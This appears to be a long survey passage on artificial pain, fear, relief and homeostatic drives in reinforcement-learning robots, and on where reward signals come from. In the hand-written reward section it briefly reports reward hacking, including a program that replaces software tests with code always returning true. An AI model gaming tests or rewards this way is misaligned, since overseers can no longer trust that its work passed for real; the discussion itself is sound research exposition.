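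To choose an action, MaxPain scales the two predictions and combines them. Elfwing and Seymour tested it in a grid world and on a delayed version of the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. They report faster early learning and much safer exploration. Later versions replaced the stored tables with deep networks. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes a version that makes more varied choices, and reports better results than other methods in simulated mazes with a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot.

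The newest version comes from Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*. It learns a goal-seeking policy and a pain-avoiding one, and each influences the other during learning. The goal-seeking policy multiplies its own preference for an action by the probability that the pain-avoiding policy gives it:

P_goal(action) ∝ P_avoid(action) × e^(η × Q(action))

where η sets how strongly expected reward counts. In simulated navigation with the same robot, Wang and Uchibe report safer behaviour and steadier learning than with the 2024 version, at a competitive level of performance.

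This method can still add reward and pain together in two ways. First, the program takes a single number at each step and treats it as reward if it is positive and punishment if it is negative. If route A's reward and pain arrive in the same step as 10 − 9 = 1, the program records a reward of 1 and no punishment. A robot with damage sensors can avoid this by sending the pain signal directly to the harm prediction. Second, the multiplication combines the two values in the exponent. Starting from equal preferences, and with pain counting as strongly as reward, P_avoid falls off as e^(−η × H), and the product is e^(η × (Q − H)). Routes A and B then tie again in the goal-seeking policy. During training the robot takes a share of its actions from the pain-avoiding policy alone, and only that share favours route B.

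Wang and Uchibe's approach learns from failures. They contrast it with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures and usually treats harm as a separate quantity with a limit.

MaxPain has also performed poorly in a game-playing task in *A Story of Two Streams* (2019), where it served as a comparison method. The competing algorithm also learned reward and punishment separately, and kept them apart more strictly, so the result is evidence against MaxPain's particular rules rather than against learning the two separately.

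### A fear model that keeps its examples

Avoiding a danger can make a robot forget it, even if the robot stores separate values. The heater robot's tag faded for this reason, and *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a related problem in deep networks. These networks train on stored experiences, often only the most recent ones. Once the robot avoids the heater, its burns drop out of the store or make up a shrinking share of it, and the network can start steering the robot back toward the heater. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it has no effect once the burns are gone from the training data.

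Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They call that number the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program puts the preceding steps in a danger store and never deletes them. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of examples from the danger store and a safe store, and subtracts the predicted fear from the target for learning Q:

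target = r + highest Q at the next percept − λ × F(next percept)

The fear factor λ scales the penalty. With λ = 2 and F = 0.9, the penalty for moving to a percept is 1.8 points, even if nothing happens there.

They tested the method on toy problems and Atari games, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe. On the toy problems, an ordinary network kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it went on learning, while the network with the fear model learned to avoid them permanently. The fear model also raised the score in Seaquest and Asteroids, and reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids. It helped most in Freeway. The fear model didn't help if the fear radius was too small, because F then rose only when it was too late to escape.

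Permanent examples can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose the heater robot has 30 images in its danger store, all showing the glow, and 10,000 in its safe store, of which 100 show the glow. The glow preceded a burn in 30 of 130 cases, or 23%. But if the fear model is trained on equal numbers of images from each store, it gets about 100 danger images of the glow for every safe one, so it would estimate the risk at about 99%.

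Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward a robot can lose because of such fear. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones, the robot loses at most λ × ε in average reward per step. With λ = 2 and 1% of the time in danger zones, the loss is at most 0.02. If the charging station is beside the heater and the best policy spends 30% of its time there, the limit rises to 0.6 out of a possible 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only where a robot rarely has to work near danger.

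### A ceiling on felt cost, and a memory for it

Maass treats pain as a constraint. In his September 2026 preprint, which reports only simulations, a worker or machine divides its time among several activities. Activity j has an expected yield y_j and an expected felt cost c_j. For each period, the program chooses the shares of time a_j that make

Σ a_j × y_j as large as possible, while Σ a_j × c_j ≤ τ

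The ceiling τ is the highest felt cost that the program allows. Maass set it to 0.38 for the simulated floor layers, based on the stress at which cartilage begins to fail.

The pain signal comes only during harmful work, so the program can measure the pain an activity causes only by trying it. Until then, it uses a value of 0. Maass proves that when the ceiling forces such a program to change its activity, it switches to the best-paid work whose pain it hasn't measured, however harmful that work is.

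A simplified case shows why it then matters whether the program has memory. Suppose a worker does one kind of work each year and has a pain ceiling of 0.38. Kneeling work pays 10 and causes pain of 0.9, carpet laying pays 8 and causes pain of 0.75, and light work pays 6 and causes pain of 0.2.

| Year | Remembers every cost | Remembers only last year's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kneeling | kneeling |
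| 2 | carpet | carpet |
| 3 | light work | kneeling |
| 4 | light work | carpet |
| 5 | light work | kneeling |

In year 3, the forgetful worker remembers that carpet laying hurts but has forgotten that kneeling does, so kneeling again looks like the best-paid painless work. It never chooses the light work. A worker that didn't remember even last year's pain would kneel every year, because no work would seem painful when it chose.

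The 2,000 simulated floor layers behaved in much the same way. Those that remembered only the latest period returned to heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career, while those with a lasting memory never did. This is why lasting memory accounted for most of the rise in average working life from 55.2 to 59.6. The signal added nothing when the floor layers had no memory, even of the latest period.

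With the signal and the lasting memory, 69.3% of the workers gained working years and none lost any. The other 30.7% would have worked until the simulation's retirement age of 65 anyway. Average career output rose from 33.7 to 36.1, although 23% produced less, because some of them gave up heavy work their knees could have withstood.

Maass also trained networks by reinforcement learning, using a memory that avoids the problem of fading tags. It permanently stores the worst pain felt in a situation, along with a safety score that rises with each harmless visit and decays over time. Avoidance is the worst pain minus the safety score. For example, if the worst pain was 0.8 and three harmless visits have raised the safety score to 0.54, avoidance is 0.26. If the score decays by 10% per step, then after ten steps elsewhere it falls to 0.19 and avoidance rises to 0.61. Turning away in time doesn't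 count as a harmless visit, so a robot's escapes don't reduce its avoidance.

### Where a simple rule does as well

Maass's floor layers could have long careers without pain. Workers that followed a fixed rule of sparing their knees from the first day lasted until age 61.5, almost two years longer than those with the pain signal and memory, but their output was lower, at 34.4. Maass excludes this rule as a baseline because a new worker can't know which work is gentlest. That is reasonable for a person starting a trade, but a robot's manufacturer often knows which movements wear out which parts. When Maass trained networks on a whole population of knees so that the networks could learn a good general schedule, the pain signal lengthened careers by only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54.

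According to Maass, a pain signal is useful only when nobody can predict what will endanger an individual body, avoiding the danger sacrifices little, and ignoring it does serious harm. He built one simulation to meet all three conditions. Each machine in a fleet had a hidden defect that made one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it, and the machine was lost after its third incident. Trained networks with both the pain signal and the memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory.

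A simulated rover did not meet the conditions, because its wear followed directly from its load. Working gently without any pain signal gave it 181 extra months of service, and the signal added only 15 more. The care robot, whose service life the memory had shortened by 34 months, could calculate how much pain an untried task would cause from the known load each task put on each motor. It immediately chose its gentlest task without needing the memory, which only made it more cautious than necessary.

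The result for floor layers also depends on the work rules in the comparison. When Maass added a rule that limited all workers' kneeling, the signal and memory shortened the average career by a year, and 44% of workers had shorter careers. He argues that such a rule already includes the protection he wanted to test. For an engineer, though, limiting hours of heavy work is a simple alternative to a pain system, and it worked better in this simulation.

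Maass shows that a robot wears itself out if its pain signal is too weak, and gives up useful work for no benefit if the signal is too strong. A range of strengths leads to the right choice if the robot can only choose between heavy and light work. But if it can divide its time between them in any proportion, only one strength does, so a setting copied from a different robot will almost certainly be wrong.

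### Does pain need its own channel?

The case for a separate harm channel rests on several claims, some better supported than others. Learning harm separately from reward lets the robot predict the worst case for harm and the best case for reward, and it keeps rare examples of harm from being lost among common rewards. But the robot can still combine the two predictions in a single sum when it chooses an action. Lipton and colleagues subtract their fear prediction from the learning target. Maass concedes that a penalty weight on pain could carry the same information as his ceiling on pain. He says he prefers the ceiling because he could set it from the mechanics of cartilage, whereas he would have had to choose the weight himself. The smooth punishment in the follow-up reaching study used only a single sum, and it gave the lowest final error.

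Raising the weight to 1.1 also makes the robot take the safe route, without any cap. Route A is then worth 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, while route B is still worth 1. A designer can have the program find the weight by raising it whenever the average harm exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

But no weight works in every case. Suppose there is also a route C, with a reward of 2 and a pain of 2. With a pain cap of 2, the robot takes C because it has the highest reward within the limit. With a weighted sum, C beats B only if the weight is below 0.5, and beats A only if the weight is above about 1.14. No weight meets both conditions, so a robot that adds up reward and pain never takes route C.

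Whether that matters depends on what the cap is for. If it applies to the average over many trips, the robot can do better than C by taking route A on two trips out of nine and route B on the rest, for an average harm of 2 and an average reward of 3. That may be acceptable for slow wear on a tyre, but not for a battery that one bad burn can destroy, where the cap has to hold on every trip. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* attributes the value of a separate punishment system to this kind of limit on losses. The designer needs a harm prediction that reward can't cancel, and must apply the cap to it before comparing rewards.

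A cap can leave the robot with no permitted action. If the room is on fire, for example, every route may exceed the cap of 2. A weighted sum would still rank the routes, but a controller with only a cap needs another rule for this case, such as taking the route with the least expected harm. Even with that rule, the cap is only as reliable as the harm predictions, and a route the robot has never tried may have a predicted harm of zero.

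## From pain to fear, relief and bodily need

A robot that learns from a damage sensor has one built-in signal, pain, and one prediction, expected harm. Designers can get richer states from these in two ways. They can compare the robot's prediction with what happened, which gives something like fear, relief or disappointment, or they can make the value of an event depend on what the robot's body needs at the time. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys models of both kinds. Some use emotion to help the agent learn, and others use it to show people something about the agent's state.

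### Fear and relief at the heater

After many burns, the heater's glow has a tag of 0.8 and its hum a tag of 0.72. Suppose the robot is wedged in a corner and can't escape. The temporal-difference error at each step shows how much worse things look than the robot had predicted:

| Step | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet room to hum | 0 + 0.9 × 0.72 − 0 | 0.65 |
| Hum to glow | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.72 | 0 |
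| Glow to burn | 0.8 − 0.8 | 0 |
| Glow to nothing, because the bars are cold | 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 |

The prediction error comes entirely at the hum. The burn adds none because the robot already expects it, although the pain signal is still 0.8. If the bars turn out to be cold, the robot has predicted 0.8 of harm and received none, and the resulting error of −0.8 is relief.

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of such errors. He calls the error joy when things turn out better than predicted, and distress when they turn out worse. Fear is distress that the agent computes in advance by simulating what might happen next, and hope is joy computed the same way. Relief and disappointment require the agent to correct an earlier forecast and register that it is doing so. A robot with only the plain learning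 rule would therefore have joy at the cold bars rather than relief. Pain is not an emotion in this theory, because its meaning is hardwired and never changes.

Each state can help the robot. Fear lets it change course before it is harmed, and disappointment makes it look elsewhere. For example, if the robot values a charging station at 5 and finds it switched off, a learning rate of 0.5 cuts that value to 2.5, and a smaller station worth 3 becomes the better choice.

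Relief can strengthen an escape. In the reaching study by Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, the actor network shifted toward actions that turned out better than predicted, and turning away from the glow is such an action. The relief shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 as the glow's tag fades, but the habit of turning can remain, because an error of zero leaves the actor unchanged. The robot would then avoid the heater without expecting harm from it. The habit only covers turning at the glow, so the robot would have only the faded tag to use when planning a new route across the room.

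### Two definitions of fear

The simplest definition of fear is expected harm, which is the tag itself. Broekens and Baarslag took this view in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014), where they identified fear and hope with the learned value of a situation. Broekens later gave this up because a learned value settles at a constant level, while emotions wear off as people get used to things. One of his examples is a study of lottery winners, who were not measurably happier a year after their win.

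The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose the glow leads to a burn only half the time, so that H(glow) settles at about 0.4. Under the 2018 definition, the robot's fear is the error it gets when it simulates the burn, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the heater burns it every time, H(glow) is 0.8 and the simulated burn gives no error, so the robot has no fear of the heater. An engineer should prefer the older definition here, because the robot should act on the value of 0.8.

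The newer definition may still fit people better, but the evidence for it is mixed. Broekens describes a hiker whose fear on a dangerous trail fades after a couple of hours. He says it fades because the hiker comes to think slipping is less likely, but that would also reduce fear under the old definition. His case for the role of simulation is more convincing. His six-year-old son climbed rocks without imagining a fall and wasn't afraid. The boy's mother did imagine a fall when she held him at the edge of a ravine, and she was afraid even though this was less dangerous than the climbing.

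### Whether the word "relief" explains anything

One could object that all this is just relabelling. The program had already computed −0.8 when the robot first turned away from the glow, and calling that number relief doesn't change the program. Broekens concedes part of this. He writes that his labels "should not be taken literally" and that a machine that computes such errors simulates emotions without feeling them, just as a weather simulation doesn't produce rain.

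But the label can be tested. If relief is a prediction error, it should grow with the harm the agent expected, fade when escapes become routine, and be absent when the agent expected to be safe. Reward and learned value don't follow this pattern, so the theory would be wrong if relief tracked either of them instead. Broekens also reports simulations, run with Moerland and Jonker, of agents walking along a slippery cliff. Simulated fear was lower when agents assumed they had more control over their actions, and higher when they imagined more possible futures or walked closer to the edge. All three results match findings in psychology.

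I̶t is weak support, though, because almost any forecast of falling would rise near an edge.

The theory faces a harder test in its prediction that a fully expected injury causes no distress. Someone who knows exactly how much an injection will hurt may still dread it. Broekens can answer that the pain stays unpleasant without being an emotion, but that answer makes the theory harder to refute. A robot's designer can leave the dispute to psychologists and check whether the error improves the robot's choices.

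### Reward as the reduction of a need

Nothing so far makes a charger more attractive when the battery is low, or a burn worse for a robot that is already damaged. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made reward depend on the state of the body. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a healthy level, or setpoint. The homeostatic drive D measures how far the variables lie from their setpoints:

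D = (Σ |setpoint − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deviations. For a robot whose only need is charge, this gives:

| Units below setpoint | Drive | Reward for one more unit of charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
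| 2 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The same unit of charge gives a reward of 5 to a robot with a low battery and 1 to a robot with a nearly full one. When the battery is already at its setpoint, another unit is a punishment because it overcharges the battery.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoints over time. Suppose the robot lets its battery fall 8 units below the setpoint, losing 64 points, and then recharges it fully, regaining 64. Without discounting, the total is zero, the same as if the battery had never run down. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regained points count as only 57.6, so the total is −6.4.

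This also keeps the robot from gaining reward overall by hurting itself and then recovering, but only if the program penalizes the harm as well as rewarding the recovery. A designer who rewarded relief or repair without punishing the earlier harm would give the robot an incentive to get hurt.

Squaring the deviations also makes rare large losses count for more than frequent small ones. Suppose one route always uses one unit of charge, while another uses none nine times out of ten and 10 units the tenth time. Both use one unit on average, but the average drive afterwards is 1 for the first route and 10 for the second. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent likewise learned to prefer a steady supply of energy to an erratic one.

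### Repair or recharge

Now suppose the robot's battery is 3 units below its setpoint, and a bent wheel puts its damage score 2 units above zero. The drive is 3² + 2² = 13. One unit of charge would reduce the drive by 5 and one unit of repair would reduce it by 3, so the robot charges first. After one unit of charge, both deviations are 2 and charging and repair would reduce the drive equally, so the robot should alternate between them from then on.

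The order changes if the damage interferes with charging. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls a body vulnerable when its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. If the robot can reach the charger only half as often because of the bent wheel, it restores half a unit of charge in the time a repair restores a full unit. Charging is then worth 9 − 6.25 = 2.75, less than the 3 for repair, so the robot should fix the wheel first.

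Whether the robot should accept a burn in order to charge also depends on the state of its body. Suppose the only working charger is next to the heater, and every unit of charge adds a unit of damage. If the robot is undamaged and its battery is 3 units down, one unit of charge lowers the drive by 5 and the burn raises it by 1. If the damage score is already 2, the burn raises that part of the drive from 4 to 9, which cancels the benefit of charging. But if the battery is 5 units down, the charge lowers the drive by 9, and the robot should accept the burn. With a fixed penalty on pain, the burn would count equally in all three cases.

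With these exponents, the value of charging doesn't depend on the damage score unless one physically affects the other. In animals, one need often suppresses another. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 to reproduce this. With n = 4 and m = 2, charging from 3 units down is still worth 5 to an undamaged robot, but only about 2.9 to one with a damage score of 3.

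Copying this from animals could be a mistake. Suppose the robot also earns a fixed 4 points for cleaning the floor. The undamaged robot still charges, because charging earns it 5. The robot with both problems gets only 2.9 points each for charging and repair, so it cleans the floor instead. The designer can avoid this by using m = 1, or by treating a dirty floor as another deviation, so that the other needs suppress it too.

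### Acting before the need arises

A drive can also lead an agent to act before anything is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a daily ethanol injection after a cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned to do the same, since a smaller deviation meant less punishment. A robot could similarly learn to charge a half-full battery after a cue that usually comes before a long job.

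Charging takes time, so the reduction in drive comes long after the robot plugs in. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals handle a similar delay by estimating from taste how much a food or drink will help. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. A robot could similarly be rewarded when its plug clicks into place. But it would then get the same reward from a socket that clicks but has no power, much as saccharin attracts animals without feeding them.

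Learning about extreme states is harder, because an agent can't safely visit them. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents moved up or down one unit at a time and were punished for every step away from the setpoint, so long runs in the wrong direction were unlikely. Of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint, none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 steps. This works for a battery that drains gradually, but not at the top of a staircase, where a robot can go from no damage to a lot of damage in one step.

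### Drives in recent agents and robots

A drive that counts deviations above and below a setpoint rewards a robot for spinning its wheels when its battery is above the setpoint, because this lowers the charge. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that a sated agent would not work to return to the edge of hunger, and gives a one-sided drive that counts only deficits. This suits a battery, but a drive for temperature must count deviations in both directions.

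Much of the recent work still uses simulated bodies. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, applies the method to feeding. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a robot study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi. The paper also describes a variant in which each need has its own learner, and the learners compete when the agent chooses an action. This resembles MaxPain's separate harm channel, but with one channel per need.

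*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses need to adjust how a navigating agent learns and decides. Its motivation signal is

M = ξ₁ × (1 − battery level) + ξ₂ × elapsed time

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 and the two ξ are weights. With both weights at 0.5, an agent with 20% of its battery left and 75% of its mission time gone has M = 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775. The paper reports that behaviour becomes more economical as resources run short. But only the first term concerns the agent's body. The second is a deadline, and the formula treats the two alike.

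### Emotions that interrupt a robot

Gadanho and Hallam tested whether an emotion model helps a robot learn. *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* (1999) starts from the idea that emotions in animals often determine when to stop one activity and begin another. A robot following a wall has no natural point at which to learn, whereas a board-game program can learn after every move. In their controller, described in *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions* (2001), the emotion model supplied the reward for Q-learning, and any significant change in the emotional state interrupted the current behaviour and triggered a new choice.

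In *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task* (Gadanho, 2003), a simulated Khepera robot had to keep up its energy in a small maze with lights in two opposite corners. It had to bump into a light to get energy, so a robot that had learned to avoid every collision would have run out. After the bump, it had to turn its back quickly, because only its rear sensors could absorb the energy. Each light ran out of energy after a few uses, so the robot had to travel between them.

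The robot chose among three ready-made behaviours: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. Gadanho compared the emotion model with random choice and with a successor that dropped the explicit emotions. Each controller ran for 100 trials of three million steps, and these averages come from the last 500,000:

| Controller | Energy, from 0 to 1 | Steps with collisions | Distance covered |
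|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion model | 0.54 | 2.1% | 1.98 |
| Successor without explicit emotions | 0.61 | 1.2% | 1.68 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 3.7% | 0.83 |

The emotion model did far better than chance, and Gadanho says it had also beaten more traditional methods in earlier experiments. But the successor had more energy and fewer collisions, though it covered less ground. So the benefit didn't depend on modelling emotions as such.

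The successor kept the two jobs and based them on three bodily variables: energy, activity, and "welfare", which drops in a collision. When all three are healthy, the robot's well-being is 0.6 per step. If a collision cuts welfare to 0.5, the change to a dangerous state contributes −0.6 once, and the low level contributes −0.16 per step until welfare starts to recover, so well-being in the first step is −0.76. Predictions also affect well-being, so a robot that needs energy gets a small bonus when it detects a light.

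Gains and losses don't cancel here, unlike in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The robot loses 0.4 when its energy drops out of the healthy state, but gains 1 when it returns. Only the lower well-being in between keeps the robot from gaining overall by running its battery down and recharging it.

The interruptions also help keep the robot from forgetting rare events, because it learns only when something significant changes. Lipton and colleagues addressed the same problem with their danger store. Gadanho also found that when similar situations had strongly opposite outcomes, networks could merge them into a neutral one. Her next controller added explicit rules for individual cases alongside the networks, and both parts improved learning. All these results come from a simulator, and she set the relative importance of energy, welfare and activity by hand.

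Cañamero's motivated robots also start from internal needs. Broekens groups her models with those that derive emotion from biological drives and internal motivation, so an event matters because of its effect on the agent's internal state. Cañamero repeats Fellous's warning that emotion should not be a separate module, and Gadanho's comparison is consistent with it. Removing the explicit emotion model did little harm as long as the bodily variables still controlled reward and interruption. But the task needed only a few simple distinctions between good and bad, so the result doesn't show that every emotion model is unnecessary.

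### From a robot's own pain to the pain of others

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics* (2019), Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposes giving robots a nervous system for pain and then a mirror neuron system, which responds both when the robot does something and when it sees someone else do it. The robot would remember what situations looked like when it was in pain. When it saw a person in a similar situation, it would recall that experience and act to reduce the person's pain. Asada expects empathy and a basic morality to develop from this, and hopes that such robots could become moral agents.

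He cites as support a brain-imaging study by Singer and colleagues, in which people watched loved ones in pain. Watching activated the parts of the brain's pain network that deal with unpleasantness, but not those that register where and how strongly something hurts. So a robot would need to connect the sight of an injury to its own evaluation of injuries, without producing a false touch signal from its own skin.

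Asada's group has built the first part, a soft touch sensor. A disk of rubber filled with iron particles sits above four flat coils, and any force on the rubber moves the disk and changes the coils' electrical properties. The sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a sharper signal than a rubbing finger, so the two are easy to tell apart. *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* (Science News, 2020) reported that the group had connected touch sensors in soft skin to Affetto, a robot modelled on a child's head, which could then signal emotions. Responding to its own pain signal with a facial expression does not show that a robot can recognise pain in others.

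Other groups have modelled separate pieces, such as how a mirror system might develop from blurry early vision. Asada lists unsolved problems, including how to connect the sensory side of pain to its emotional side, how the robot could recall its own experience when it sees another's, and how it could choose an action that helps. He calls the moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now. He still posed the recognition of others' pain as a question in the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind*. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada gives no empirical evidence that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain or become aware of anyone else's.

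Recognising another's pain would also not be enough to make a robot help. In one condition of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, each agent can observe its partner's internal state. If the agent's reward depends only on its own drive, this information gives it no reason to recharge its partner unless doing so benefits the agent. The designer could add the partner's deviation to the agent's drive, for example at half weight. Raising the partner's battery from 3 units below its target to 2 would then lower the agent's drive by 2.5, so the agent would help whenever helping increased the drive from its own needs by less than that.

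Even then, a robot that judges others by its own pain can misjudge them, because their bodies differ. A steel gripper may rest on a 60 °C surface many times without any pain signal, so the robot does not tag the sight of that surface as painful. When a child reaches for the same surface, the robot has no memory of pain from which to predict that the child could be burned.

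## Built-in and learned reward signals

Every evaluative tag traces back to something the robot did not learn. The heater's hum got its tag from the glow, the glow got its tag from the burn, and the burn was bad because the designer had written a temperature limit into the program. Batali and Grundy (1996) explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* why such a chain has to end. Learning improves behaviour only if something evaluates which changes are improvements. If the animal learned that evaluation too, another evaluation must have guided the learning, and so on forever. At least one evaluation must therefore exist before any learning starts.

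The argument sets a minimum of one, but leaves open who supplies it and how much it should cover. For robots and simulated agents, there are four main sources:

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer | An idea of what is good and bad for the robot | A formula that turns sensor readings into reward | The robot earns reward in ways the programmer didn't foresee |
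| Simulated evolution | A measure of fitness and very many simulated lives | Inherited signals, evaluations or responses | The result suits the simulated world, which may differ from the real one |
| A learning algorithm | An outer measure of success and a particular learner | A reward fitted to that learner | The reward may mislead a different learner, or the same one elsewhere |
| People or language models | Judgements of behaviour, or a description of the task | A reward model or a reward program | The people can't see some harms, or the description omits them |

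### Writing the reward by hand

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) says that most rewards come from a function that a person programs to map observations and actions to numbers. He argues that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if someone has to write such a function before a robot can enter each new environment. A damage signal avoids part of this problem because the same temperature limit works in a living room and a kitchen.

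But a hand-written reward depends only on what its formula measures. *Reward Function Design* describes a boat in the video game Coast Runners that got a high score in an undesired way, and a program that could earn a reward for passing software tests by replacing the tests with code that always returns "true". Similarly, if the heater robot's only thermometer is in its front bumper, the robot could take the short route past the hot bars in reverse, melting its rear casing while the pain signal stays at zero.

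The designer must also decide how specific the built-in signals should be. In their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), Pfeifer and Scheier describe this as a trade-off, because a very specific value system restricts what the robot can do, while a very general one gives it too little guidance. A specific signal such as "orange light is bad" protects the heater robot from the first day, but it also keeps the robot away from a charger with an orange lamp and doesn't protect it from a black hotplate. "Breaking down is bad" is general enough to cover every danger, but the robot receives that signal only once, when it has broken down and can no longer learn from it.

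The temperature limit lies between the two. It covers heaters, stoves and hotplates, but not stairs, and the robot has to learn what each hot object looks like. A designer can ease the trade-off by adding similar signals for impacts and motor overload, but each new signal needs its own threshold and its own weight relative to the others.

### Evolving a pain signal

Evolution can take over some of these decisions. In *The Evolution of Pain*, Acerbi and Parisi (2007) point out that the light an animal sees exists whether or not the animal has eyes, but a damaged body sends no pain signal unless evolution has produced one. The response to that signal has to evolve too.

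They first tested the response alone. A population of 100 simulated organisms searched for food, each in its own copy of a square world. A small neural network controlled how far each organism turned and moved. Its inputs were the distance and direction of the nearest food, and a pain signal that was 1 when the body was damaged and 0 otherwise. Damage occurred at random and lasted 20 steps. An organism gained 1 point of fitness for each piece of food, and lost 2 for each step on which it moved while in pain. After 500 steps, the 20 fittest each had five offspring, which inherited their parent's network connections with occasional random changes.

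After 1,000 generations, the organisms stopped moving on 90% of the steps on which they received the pain signal, but on only about 15% of all steps, roughly how often they were in pain. (The paper gives the chance of damage as 0.01% per step, but that would make pain far rarer. A chance of 1% fits the result.) The connection from the pain input to movement had become strongly negative, while the connection to turning stayed near zero because turning carried no penalty.

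In the second simulation, the pain signal evolved too. Each organism inherited a gene between 0 and 1 that set how much random noise disturbed its pain input. The first generation had values between 0.9 and 1, so its networks could not detect whether the body was damaged. After about 200 generations the average had fallen below 0.1, and by the end the organisms were about as fit as those that had received a clean signal from the start.

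Acerbi and Parisi supplied a connection from the body to the network, and evolution only had to remove the noise from it, so the experiment does not show pain evolving from nothing. They also set a penalty of 2 points for moving while damaged. Since a step can earn at most 1 point of food, resting was always the better choice when damaged.

The evolved response of resting when in pain would be disastrous for the heater robot. When it touched the hot bars, the pain signal would make it stop with its bumper still against them. Resting worked in the simulation because damage came at random wherever the organism was, so moving away did not help. How well an evolved response works depends on how closely the simulated dangers match the real ones.

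The organisms also learned nothing during their lives, so their pain signal inhibited movement but did not teach them to avoid anything. Acerbi and Parisi name such learning as a next step.

### Evolving the evaluation that guides learning

An earlier simulation combined evolution with learning. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether an agent could learn if natural selection was the only feedback. Each agent had two neural networks. One chose actions, and the other evaluated the results and controlled the training of the first. The agent inherited its evaluations, which determined what it learned to do. Populations that could both learn and evolve were more successful than populations that could do only one.

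In the heater robot, this would be like inheriting the tag H, which evaluates a situation, rather than the pain signal h from which the robot learns its tags. If heaters started to glow blue instead of orange, an inherited tag for orange light would be useless until evolution changed it, but a robot that inherited the pain signal could learn to tag blue light after a few burns. Ackley and Littman's agents were less vulnerable to such changes than this comparison suggests, because their evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs.

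Batali and Grundy thought that including health and energy in the input made the task too easy, since they also determined which agents died and which reproduced. They wanted to know whether agents could evolve to recognize what affects their fitness when nothing in the input is marked as the agent's body. One of their worlds has 16 states, written as four binary digits, and each of the four actions flips one digit. States with exactly two 1s add a point of fitness, states with three or four 1s subtract a point, and the rest are neutral. An agent in state 0111 should therefore flip one of its 1s, but its input doesn't indicate which states are good or bad.

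In some of these simulations, the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning toward fitter actions. The evaluations also had systematic errors, which often helped by exploiting regularities in the world, making important features easier to learn, or encoding a useful strategy directly. So a signal that accurately reflects an event's effect on fitness is not always the best one to learn from.

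Evolving a reward signal takes far more lifetimes than any real robot could live through. Each run of Acerbi and Parisi's simulation used 100,000. A manufacturer could evolve a pain signal in a simulator and install it in a robot, but the simulator's programmers would then have decided what counts as damage. The grounding problem includes the question of whether an evolved signal is any more the robot's own than one written by a programmer.

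### The best reward for a limited learner

Why should a useful reward be inaccurate? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question a mathematical form. They separate the fitness F, which measures how well a whole life went, from the reward r, which the learner receives step by step. The best reward for a learner A is

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], with h ~ ⟨A(r), env⟩ and env ~ P

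R is the set of rewards the learner could have, and P gives the probability that it is born into each environment. The history h is everything that happens during the learner's life in that environment as it learns from r. E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. So one tries each reward in many simulated lives, scores the lives by F, which the learner never sees, and keeps the reward with the highest average score.

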